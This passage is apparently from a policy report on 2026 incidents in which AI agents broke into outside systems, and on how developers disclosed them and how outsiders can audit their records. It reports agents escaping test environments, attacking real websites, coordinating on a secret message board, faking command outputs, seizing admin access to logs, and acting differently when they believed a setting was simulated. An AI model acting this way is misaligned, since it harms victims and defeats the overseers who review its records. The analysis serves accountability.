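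In an October experiment, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task about a mathematics benchmark that belongs to the research group Epoch AI. On October 20, about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch's live website, and Epoch noticed. The case was in the news by November 16, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Google did not run the experiment, so it might have had no record of the event. A reporting duty that falls only on a model's developer is therefore poorly suited to cases like this.

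OpenAI's agents also reached government websites. In June one of them accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's lawsuit against the company mentions Australian government sites but, according to IBTimes UK, gives no dates. In the United States, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside laboratory, detected a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumably connected to OpenAI.

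### How long each disclosure took

The table shows the delay between the start of each event and the first public account of it by anyone. Where only the month of an event is known, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Event | Happened | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public heard, and from whom | Days to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 13, on its own | July 16, Hugging Face | 5 |
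| OpenAI agent accesses an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 or later | July 30, Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Anthropic model enters other companies' systems (fourth incident) | January | August | Unknown | After August 31, Anthropic | At least 213 |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9, Philadelphia police | 83 |
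| Anthropic model files one visa application | May | Late September | October 8 | October 9 or 10, State Department and press | 131–162 |
| Anthropic model files 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September 2026 | October 8, 2026 | October 9 or 10, 2026, State Department and press | 404–435 or 39–70 |
| Anthropic model reaches Georgia voter totals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October, Axios | Unknown |
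| Models act without authorisation in the UK institute's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 4, the institute | Unknown |
| Gemini agents probe Epoch AI's website | October 20 | Unknown | On its own, date unknown | By November 16, Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | At most 27 |
| Meta agent reaches an outside organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September 20, Meta | Unknown |

Most of the known delay came before the developer noticed anything. The false tip became public after 83 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. It then took nine days to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have brought that notice forward by six days but would not have shortened the time before discovery. For the earliest of the three July incidents, discovery took between 85 and 114 days, and notifying the victims took three more days.

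Better monitoring could shorten the delay before an incident is detected. According to California's complaint, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

The usual delays are probably longer than these, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has disclosed. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and outsiders cannot tell how many resemble the cases in the table. California has alleged that OpenAI had not made most of its losses of control public, which also suggests that some incidents remain undisclosed, though a loss of control need not be a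 successful attack.

According to Inc. Russia, California alleges that OpenAI privately told dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that some of these cases involved employees' personal data. Most of the cases had not been made public. A private notice lets an organisation change its passwords, but it does not warn others using the same software, and employees whose data was involved find out only if their employer tells them.

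### Who spoke first, and what followed

The table has nine disclosures if we leave out the Australian case and count the visa applications once. Someone other than the developer disclosed the incident first in five: a victim in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases, a journalist in the Georgia case, a government tester in the UK case, and Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs in the Gemini case. The developer disclosed it first in three. The order is unclear for the visa applications, because Anthropic published its report at about the time the State Department gave reporters the numbers.

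The first party to disclose an incident had not always discovered it. The Philadelphia police issued their press release on the morning of October 9, a few hours before Anthropic's report, but they knew about the tip only because Anthropic had told them. Hugging Face and Epoch AI noticed the agents without being told. Both are technology organisations with staff who watch their systems closely, whereas the two companies that Anthropic first contacted in July had noticed nothing. A protection that relied on victims to notice incidents would therefore work best for those who least need help.

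OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin the review that uncovered the April break-ins, and preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the January break-in. The later, broader search turned up the police tip. Hugging Face's original post also gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare with the credentials they found. Without it, they might have fixed their own systems but taken longer to understand what had happened elsewhere.

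It is less certain that one company's disclosure prompts searches across the industry. In July, Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, and Meta's case became public within about two months, but that is too little to show that one led to the other. The UK institute found its cases in its own tests. Anthropic also had an unusual reason to look, because it ran similar cyber evaluations to OpenAI's and could see that the same thing might have happened to it. An unfamiliar kind of incident might prompt fewer searches.

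The developers had legal discretion over nearly all of these disclosures. Even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, and the White House demanded notification only on October 9, after Anthropic had contacted it. The clearest sign of an existing duty is a promise by Hugging Face, a victim, to contact any affected customers or partners directly "as required", which suggests that it had ordinary data breach rules in mind.

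### How much each account revealed

The accounts gave readers very different amounts of information:

- Hugging Face described the effects and its response within days, but it could not say who was responsible.
- OpenAI's technical report gave a dated chronology, with the number of systems affected and the company's own missed signals. It left one affected service unnamed, calling it "Organization 1".
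- Anthropic's July post gave the number of runs searched, the models involved and what each prompt had told them about the internet. The company later published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can compare the model's words with its actions. It did not name the three organisations.
- Anthropic's October report described types of behaviour, and readers learned the names of two agencies from the agencies themselves.

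Withholding names is a courtesy to a company that has suffered a break-in through no fault of its own, and naming it could attract other attackers before it has repaired the damage. But the people whose data was in the database that Opus 4.7 downloaded could not learn from Anthropic's posts that they were affected, so they depended on the unnamed company to tell them. A disclosure made after the weakness was fixed could name the company or at least confirm that it had told its users.

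### What earlier tests foretold

The blackmail result that Anthropic published in May 2025 involved only a fictional engineer, so users could take precautions before anything similar happened to a real one. Most of the disclosures of 2026 came after outsiders had been affected. Hugging Face, for example, could replace its stolen credentials by then, but it was too late to prevent the theft.

But the 2025 tests did not predict these particular events. No account of the 2026 incidents describes a model threatening a person or facing the pressures in the blackmail study, which were a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. OpenAI says its agents were trying to solve the evaluation tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. In both years, though, models took harmful steps toward a goal when acceptable ways of reaching it were blocked or had failed.

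In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real. By contrast, when Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in 2026, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A model asked to run an office may behave well because it suspects a test, while a model told to break into a computer can take the same suspicion as permission. A stated belief that affects a model's behaviour one way in a test may have the opposite effect in real use.

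More recent test reports came closer. In April 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview left its test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher. According to Futurism, the model then posted about its success on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other reports described the same model searching for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. By early summer, a careful reader could have concluded that such models might leave a test environment and ignore limits. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems in January, and in April nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

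Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the two newer models in about 30%. So the tendency was easy to measure once someone thought of the test. The blackmail tests could not have revealed it, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on them and an early version of its successor broke out in January.

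## How outsiders can check that a disclosure is true and complete

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Readers have to ask separately whether a company's account is true and whether it leaves anything out. When Anthropic reported in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, those organisations could compare the claim with their own logs. But nobody outside the company could have known that the list was missing a fourth entry, which Anthropic itself did not find until August.

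Omissions are harder to check than claims. An investigator can start from the model, date or system that a claim names, but to show that nothing is missing, they have to look everywhere an incident could have left a trace. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own records, missed an incident. Outsiders can therefore hardly ever certify that a disclosure is complete, though they can often estimate how much might be missing.

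### Rerunning a published test

To rerun a test, outsiders need the prompts, the tools, the scoring rule and the same version of the model. They have all of these for Anthropic's blackmail study, as long as the developers keep the models available. If a model's true blackmail rate is 84%, and the developer and an outsider each run the test 100 times, their results will differ by more than ten percentage points only about one time in 20. So if the developer published 84% and the outsider gets 60%, either the published figure is wrong or something about the model or the test has changed.

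Outsiders can confirm a published result by rerunning the test, but this does not reveal results that the developer never published. They also cannot rerun tests on a model that the developer has withdrawn or never released.

### The investigation at OpenAI's offices

The most detailed public example of outsiders inspecting a developer's records concerns the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both nonprofit research groups.

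OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' secret message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, and keeping an encrypted copy at least allows someone to test it later.

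The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI asked for one of these, whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. That period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

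The independent researchers who investigated the breach did not confirm OpenAI's account of it. Greenblatt (2026) repeats in a shorter summary for Redwood that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still cannot see the missing text, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it and does not think it changes the findings. Other developers could easily arrange a similar statement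 for any document they redact.

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can publish without the airline's permission. The investigators at OpenAI had little power by comparison. But OpenAI let them in although no law required it to, and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. Without that access, the public would have had only the company's account of how the agents behaved.

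The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. As long as those researchers need a company's invitation, the companies with the most to hide can choose not to invite them.

Outsiders can also review a developer's reasoning without gathering evidence of their own. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 concluded that the risk of the model's actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but doubted some of the evidence and arguments. A review like this is better at finding weak arguments than missing facts, because the reviewers depend on the developer for the evidence.

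### Records that are missing or altered

Wijk and colleagues tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the action in the transcripts that had posted each one. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, many of the messages would have had no author in the set. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

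The same method would work wherever two sets of records ought to match. It is weaker here because both sets came from OpenAI, and a company that wanted to hide something could remove records from both. The check would be stronger if one set came from somebody else, such as server logs from the victim or bills for computing time from a cloud provider.

Outsiders cannot check a disclosure against records the company has already erased. On July 6, while OpenAI was dealing with agents that had taken over a shared software service, it switched to a fresh copy of the service. OpenAI says this wiped every message on the earlier board. The investigators saw a single transcript from before the wipe, and for the days leading up to it they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to destroy evidence, and wiping and rebuilding is a normal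 way to remove an intruder. But a rule requiring engineers to copy the system first would have preserved the messages.

The agents were another threat to the records. In 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, the investigators found that agents had faked results that their commands had never produced. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones. By July 19 agents had also gained administrator access to the machines running the message board. OpenAI copied the board the next day, so agents could have altered it first. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. A developer can reduce this danger by immediately sending its logs to a separate system that agents cannot read or change.

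Investigators need more than transcripts, which cannot show who decided to let a suspicious run continue. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of what agents did and of any changes to their tasks or permissions, along with the company's documented safeguards and the chain of approval. SB 53's reporting rules do not require companies to keep an agent's logs for any set period.

Keeping every log from real use puts people's privacy at risk, because the logs contain their private messages. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from records with the names removed. The risk is much smaller for test runs, where the people are usually fictional, so there is little excuse for deleting those logs early.

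### How many records an auditor has to read

Outsiders with access to a developer's archive rarely have time to read it all, so they read a sample. Suppose one record in a thousand shows the behaviour they are looking for. The formula used earlier for test runs without blackmail also gives the number of random records, n, needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

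If a behaviour appears in one of every 1,000 records, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. That number is almost the same whether the archive holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. With 1,000 records the chance is only 63%, and with 100 it is about 10%. These figures assume that the auditor always recognises the behaviour. If the auditor notices it only 80% of the time, the number needed rises to about 3,750.

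A random sample can understate how often a harmful behaviour occurs if the developer chooses which records the auditor can draw from. For example, if 1,000 records in an archive of a million show the behaviour, the developer could set aside some of those 1,000 before the auditor arrives, then let the auditor draw 3,000 at random from the rest.

| Share of the revealing records that the developer sets aside | Revealing records left | Auditor's chance of seeing at least one |
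|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95% |
| Half | 500 | 78% |
| 90% | 100 | 26% |
| 99% | 10 | 3% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the auditor could read every remaining record and still find nothing. An honest developer might still withhold records because they concern a problem it has already fixed, or because a customer's contract forbids sharing them.

Selection can also bias a sample in the other direction. For the first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is useful for learning how agents broke in, but it would omit most agents that stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This set is a much better basis for estimating what share of those agents joined the attack.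 The investigators revised and expanded their report significantly as they received more data.

The safest procedure is for the developer to finalize a complete, numbered list of its records before the auditor randomly chooses which ones to check. The auditor can then compare the length of the list with an outside figure, such as the number of runs a cloud company billed to the developer. Without that comparison, the developer could leave records off the list unnoticed.

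Random sampling works much less well for very rare events. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random sample would have to cover about 39% of the archive, or 55,000 runs, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic therefore used automated searches. In its later scan of about 481 million transcripts, a first filter excluded roughly 472 million from closer review.

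An auditor could read 3,000 of those unexamined transcripts, chosen at random. If none contained a break-in, the true rate would probably be below one in a thousand. But one in a thousand of 472 million is 472,000, so a clean sample would be far from proving that Anthropic had found every case. The auditor would learn more by planting a few hundred realistic fake break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the filter catches. If it caught 95%, outsiders would have some reason to trust it to catch real break-ins, at least those that resemble the fakes.

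### Proving that nobody changed a record

Cryptography can show that a record has stayed the same without revealing its contents. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint.

A developer could compute a fingerprint of each day's logs, include the previous day's fingerprint in the calculation, and deposit the result with a regulator every evening. Months later, an auditor could repeat the calculation from the logs. If someone had altered an entry for July 8 after that day's deposit, the fingerprints for July 8 and every later day would not match the deposited ones. Until the audit, the regulator would hold only the fingerprints, which don't reveal what the logs contain, so the developer would give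 away no trade secrets.

Developers could do the same with their tests. Before running a test, a developer would deposit a fingerprint of the scenario, its purpose and the planned number of runs. The developer could not then rewrite the purpose to fit SB 53's exclusion for elicited deception. If it had to deposit every scenario it tried, it would also find it harder to drop dull ones unnoticed.

However, a fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed since the deposit. The faked command outputs in OpenAI's transcripts would have had valid fingerprints, because the records were already false when the system wrote them. If a company never logs an event, it has nothing to fingerprint. If it deletes a fingerprinted log, the fingerprint shows that the log existed but cannot be used to recover it.

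More ambitious methods use secure hardware or mathematical proofs to certify that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Outsiders could then confirm that the model in a published test was the one the company sells, though the mathematical proofs take far more computation than running the model. Even a flawless proof would not show whether the company had run other tests without disclosing them.

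### People on the inside

Interviews can lead investigators to records they would not have known to request. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the investigation covered. Employees can also explain who knew what and when, and why nobody stopped a run. But people forget, and an employee who talks with the employer's permission may be guarded.

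People also notice things that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service faults, so the share could be quite different for models breaking into other companies. A protection that relied entirely on automated logs would still probably miss some incidents.

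Whistleblowing is one of the few checks that can reveal an omission without the company's cooperation. SB 53 mainly protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

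The people who see an incident first may have other jobs, such as a contractor who reads transcripts. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, but much of the worrying behaviour of 2026 apparently broke no reporting rule, so an employee who revealed it might have had no violation to report. SB 53's protection covers reports to the authorities and within the company, but does not mention newspapers or outside researchers.

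A more orderly arrangement is to place evaluators inside the company permanently, with access similar to that of employees, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November. These evaluators could see an incident as it happened and ask for logs before anyone wiped them. They would have been useful at OpenAI on July 5, when staff knew that agents had taken control of a service but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun. To be an effective check, they would need the right to choose what they look at and to tell a regulator what they find without asking the company first. After sharing an office with the company's staff for years, they might also come to see its problems the way the staff do.

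### When a company may have broken its own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare what a company did with what it promised. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk, but according to the Midas Project it did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

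OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, the company had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe the model had that ability.

The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke its promise remains an allegation by a campaign group. The two sides could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether the promise was broken. Better access to records would not have settled the argument, but clearer wording in the framework might have prevented it. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so critics could fairly object that it was interpreting the rule just when it needed to comply.

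California's attorney general can legally demand evidence, which METR could not. In August he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state therefore did not have to accept OpenAI's choice of dates and questions.

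California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 15. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. These allegations concern the subjects that METR and Redwood had to leave out. If the case reaches trial, both sides can question witnesses under oath, and a court can decide which account is true. But that could take years, and a settlement might leave much of the evidence unpublished. A lawsuit is a powerful way to establish what happened in one incident, but it is much too slow to warn other companies.

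### Audit rules in Illinois, California and Washington

An independent audit is meant to find problems before they reach a court. Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires audits. That requirement and the state's duty to have a safety framework both start in January 2028. Auditors will presumably spend much of their time checking whether companies follow their frameworks, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how difficult that can be. If a framework is vague, an auditor may be unable to establish that the company violated it, and if it promises little, even a perfect audit will show only that the company did the little it promised.

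California's SB 53 contains no comparable audit duty, but Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in the state in 2025, provides for a register of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report their misconduct. The register would help developers and regulators find and identify auditors, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor can read a model's transcripts competently.

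At the federal level, audits depend on a promise in the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different examinations.

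At a meeting on December 3, each company agreed with the White House to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

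The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. This could be useful if the companies let them help set demanding standards, but the companies may equally well choose standards they already meet. A company can easily announce that it has hired an auditor by a deadline, but that does not show what the auditor is allowed to see. Readers would need to know whether each contract allows the auditor to choose which records to examine, speak to staff alone and publish a critical conclusion.

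### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, the company that needs a good result hires the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one. Financial auditing has the same conflict, and long experience and detailed rules have never fully removed it.

Some evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in 2013 on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom falsely reported pollution just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

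AI regulators could copy most of this by charging every large developer a fee and assigning auditors themselves. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier model, and some of them also want to do other business with the developers. Checking an auditor's work would also be harder, because two competent people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent was deceiving anyone, whereas a second pollution inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney.

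METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for such assessments. Wijk and colleagues did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Calling this a fee would be unfair, since they spent it on the investigation, but an outside group without a large budget may depend on the developer for tools as well as records. A public fund for computing costs would remove the dependence on developers for tools, at a small fraction of what these companies spend on training.

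Auditors can be under pressure to preserve their relationships with companies, as well as financial pressure. The investigators explain that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and they knew that a painful report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

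Careers can create similar ties. In a Carnegie Endowment report calling for California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, Ziosi and others disclose that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives incident reports. This does not imply anything improper. The field is small, and developers want to hire the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Waiting periods between auditing a company and working for it would reduce the conflict, but would also shrink an already small pool of auditors.

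### Models that behave well for the inspector

An AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected, so an auditor who reruns standard scenarios may measure only how the model behaves during audits. Records of ordinary use are better evidence, because the model produced them before anyone planned to inspect it. An auditor who needs new tests can build them from these records and compare the results with what the model did in practice. If the model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in none of the tests, the tests are not measuring how it behaves in ordinary use.

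Auditors also have to be careful with a model's explanation of its own conduct. The written reasoning in a transcript can mislead, as Anthropic found when it had to correct its first account of the July incidents. Investigators can treat the reasoning as a lead and test it against what the model did. If an agent writes that it thinks a server is simulated, investigators can change the evidence that the server is real, run the agent again and see whether it stops.

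The breach at Hugging Face produced far more text than people could read, so Wijk and colleagues used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and roughly 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that people did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

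The investigators found no case in which Sol lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also argued, convincingly, that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. An easy improvement would be to have a rival developer's model analyse the same records, and have people read a random sample of the passages on which the two models disagree. Both models might miss the same things, so people should also read some of the passages on which the models agree.

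### Agents that nobody claims

All these checks require investigators to know which developer to question, and Hugging Face at first did not know. A victim's logs usually show internet addresses and stolen credentials, which don't identify a model. In this case the agents had also broken into another company's customer environment and worked through it, so the addresses could lead investigators to someone uninvolved in the attack.

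OpenAI eventually made the connection from files its agents had stored. Victims could make such discoveries faster by sending every large developer a distinctive piece of evidence, such as a file name the intruder used, and asking each to search its logs. A regulator could organise this and require written answers by a deadline, so that it could check any denials later. The method depends on developers keeping their logs and searching them honestly.

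Checking the developer's logs fails if the agent runs on an openly available model, because anyone can download the model and run it on private computers where the developer keeps no log. It can also be unclear which model an agent used even when its operator is known, as with the agents that probed Epoch AI's website. If those agents used Google's own service, Google's logs could show whether they ran on Gemini.

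Developers could also attach a digital signature to the web requests their agents make, so that a website could tell immediately which company to contact. This would work well for an agent that misbehaves while using its normal tools, such as the one that filed visa applications. It would be much less reliable for an agent that has escaped its test environment and sends its traffic through someone else's computer, because the developer's system would no longer be signing the requests.

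## Whether reports lead to fewer incidents

An incident report protects people only if someone acts on it. Suppose a developer reports that an agent under test reached the internet through a server that supplies software packages. An official has to triage the report, recognising that it matters more than the others that arrived that week. Investigators then have to find out why the route was open, the developer has to close it, and someone has to check the repair, ideally by letting another agent try the same route. Other developers with similar servers need to hear about the fault. If it keeps recurring, a regulator may have to change the rules.

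The laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate in detail how a report is filed but barely regulate what happens afterwards. GovAI asks lawmakers to make developers plan how to fix their failures, to check whether they carry out those plans, and to ensure that the lessons reach the whole industry. It adds that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely either.

AI reporting laws are too new to have had a measurable effect on harm, so the evidence comes from other fields. The table shows which parts of the older American systems are mandatory.

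| Field | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Operators notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain malfunctions | Pilots and other staff report close calls to NASA |
| Hospitals | Hospitals report certain harms to a state or to Medicare's regulator | Staff report events inside the hospital, and hospitals tell outside groups about some of them |
| Data breaches | Companies notify the people whose data leaked and, in some states, a regulator | Companies may give notices that the law does not require |
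| Workplace safety publicity | The regulator publishes violations that its own inspectors found | None |

### Where hospital reports get lost

Hospitals show most clearly where reports get lost, because the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made its own count of the harm. It identified harmful events among a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and then checked whether the hospitals' systems had recorded them. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimates that the systems recorded 14% of the harm in a sample from October 2008. Staff did not regard 61% of the events as reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff commonly report but had not reported in these cases.

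A second review, of patients discharged in October 2018, found better recording. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals gave information on 266 harmful events. Their systems had recorded 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the other 16%. The inspector general could see what happened after 48 of the recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as training or closer monitoring.

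If the other recorded events led to improvements about as often as those 48, only about 22 of the 266 events, or 8%, led to any improvement. Counting all the unclear events as recorded raises the figure to about 12%. Some of the improvements may not have prevented any harm.

Legal duties to report helped less than one might expect. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to an outside authority, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The sample is small, and the events they had to report were probably more serious, so the law may not explain why hospitals reported a third of those events but only about a tenth of the rest. In the earlier period, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that 12% of harmful events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all events. Most of the missing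 reports concerned events that the hospital's own system had never identified. Anthropic likewise did not identify its January 2026 break-in for about seven months.

*Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reported incidents ended with written recommendations for preventing a repeat. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* warns that staff who never hear what came of their reports can become disillusioned, which probably deters them from reporting again. The state AI laws carry the same risk, since agencies need not reply to members of the public who report an incident.

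Better recording has not obviously made patients much safer. Between 2008 and 2018, the share of harmful events that hospitals recorded rose from 14% to at least 35%. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008, and about a quarter did in October 2018. The two reviews may have counted harm slightly differently, and the rate might have risen without better recording, but these figures do not support the hope that more reports alone will sharply reduce harm.

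Regulators can also fail to follow advice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* made three recommendations to federal agencies, including a shared definition of harm. The inspector general's public tracker lists all three as unimplemented, and one of those as closed. A similar public list for AI incidents would at least show which developers had promised a fix and not made it.

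### How aviation separates learning from blame

Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain malfunctions, such as a flight control failure, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. International rules also require no-blame investigations to find the causes of near misses, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

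Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can also report close calls in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. NASA quotes the FAA as reasoning that people would report more if the regulator did not receive the raw reports. People who report can get limited immunity from penalties, but the scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

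Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, says the system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Staff sort them by their safety content and remove identifying details before entering them in a database. According to NASA, the system had released more than 6,000 safety alerts by the time it had received more than 1.4 million reports. That is about one alert for every 230 reports. NASA says one alert, about an oscillating aircraft wing, contributed to the FAA taking action on the problem.

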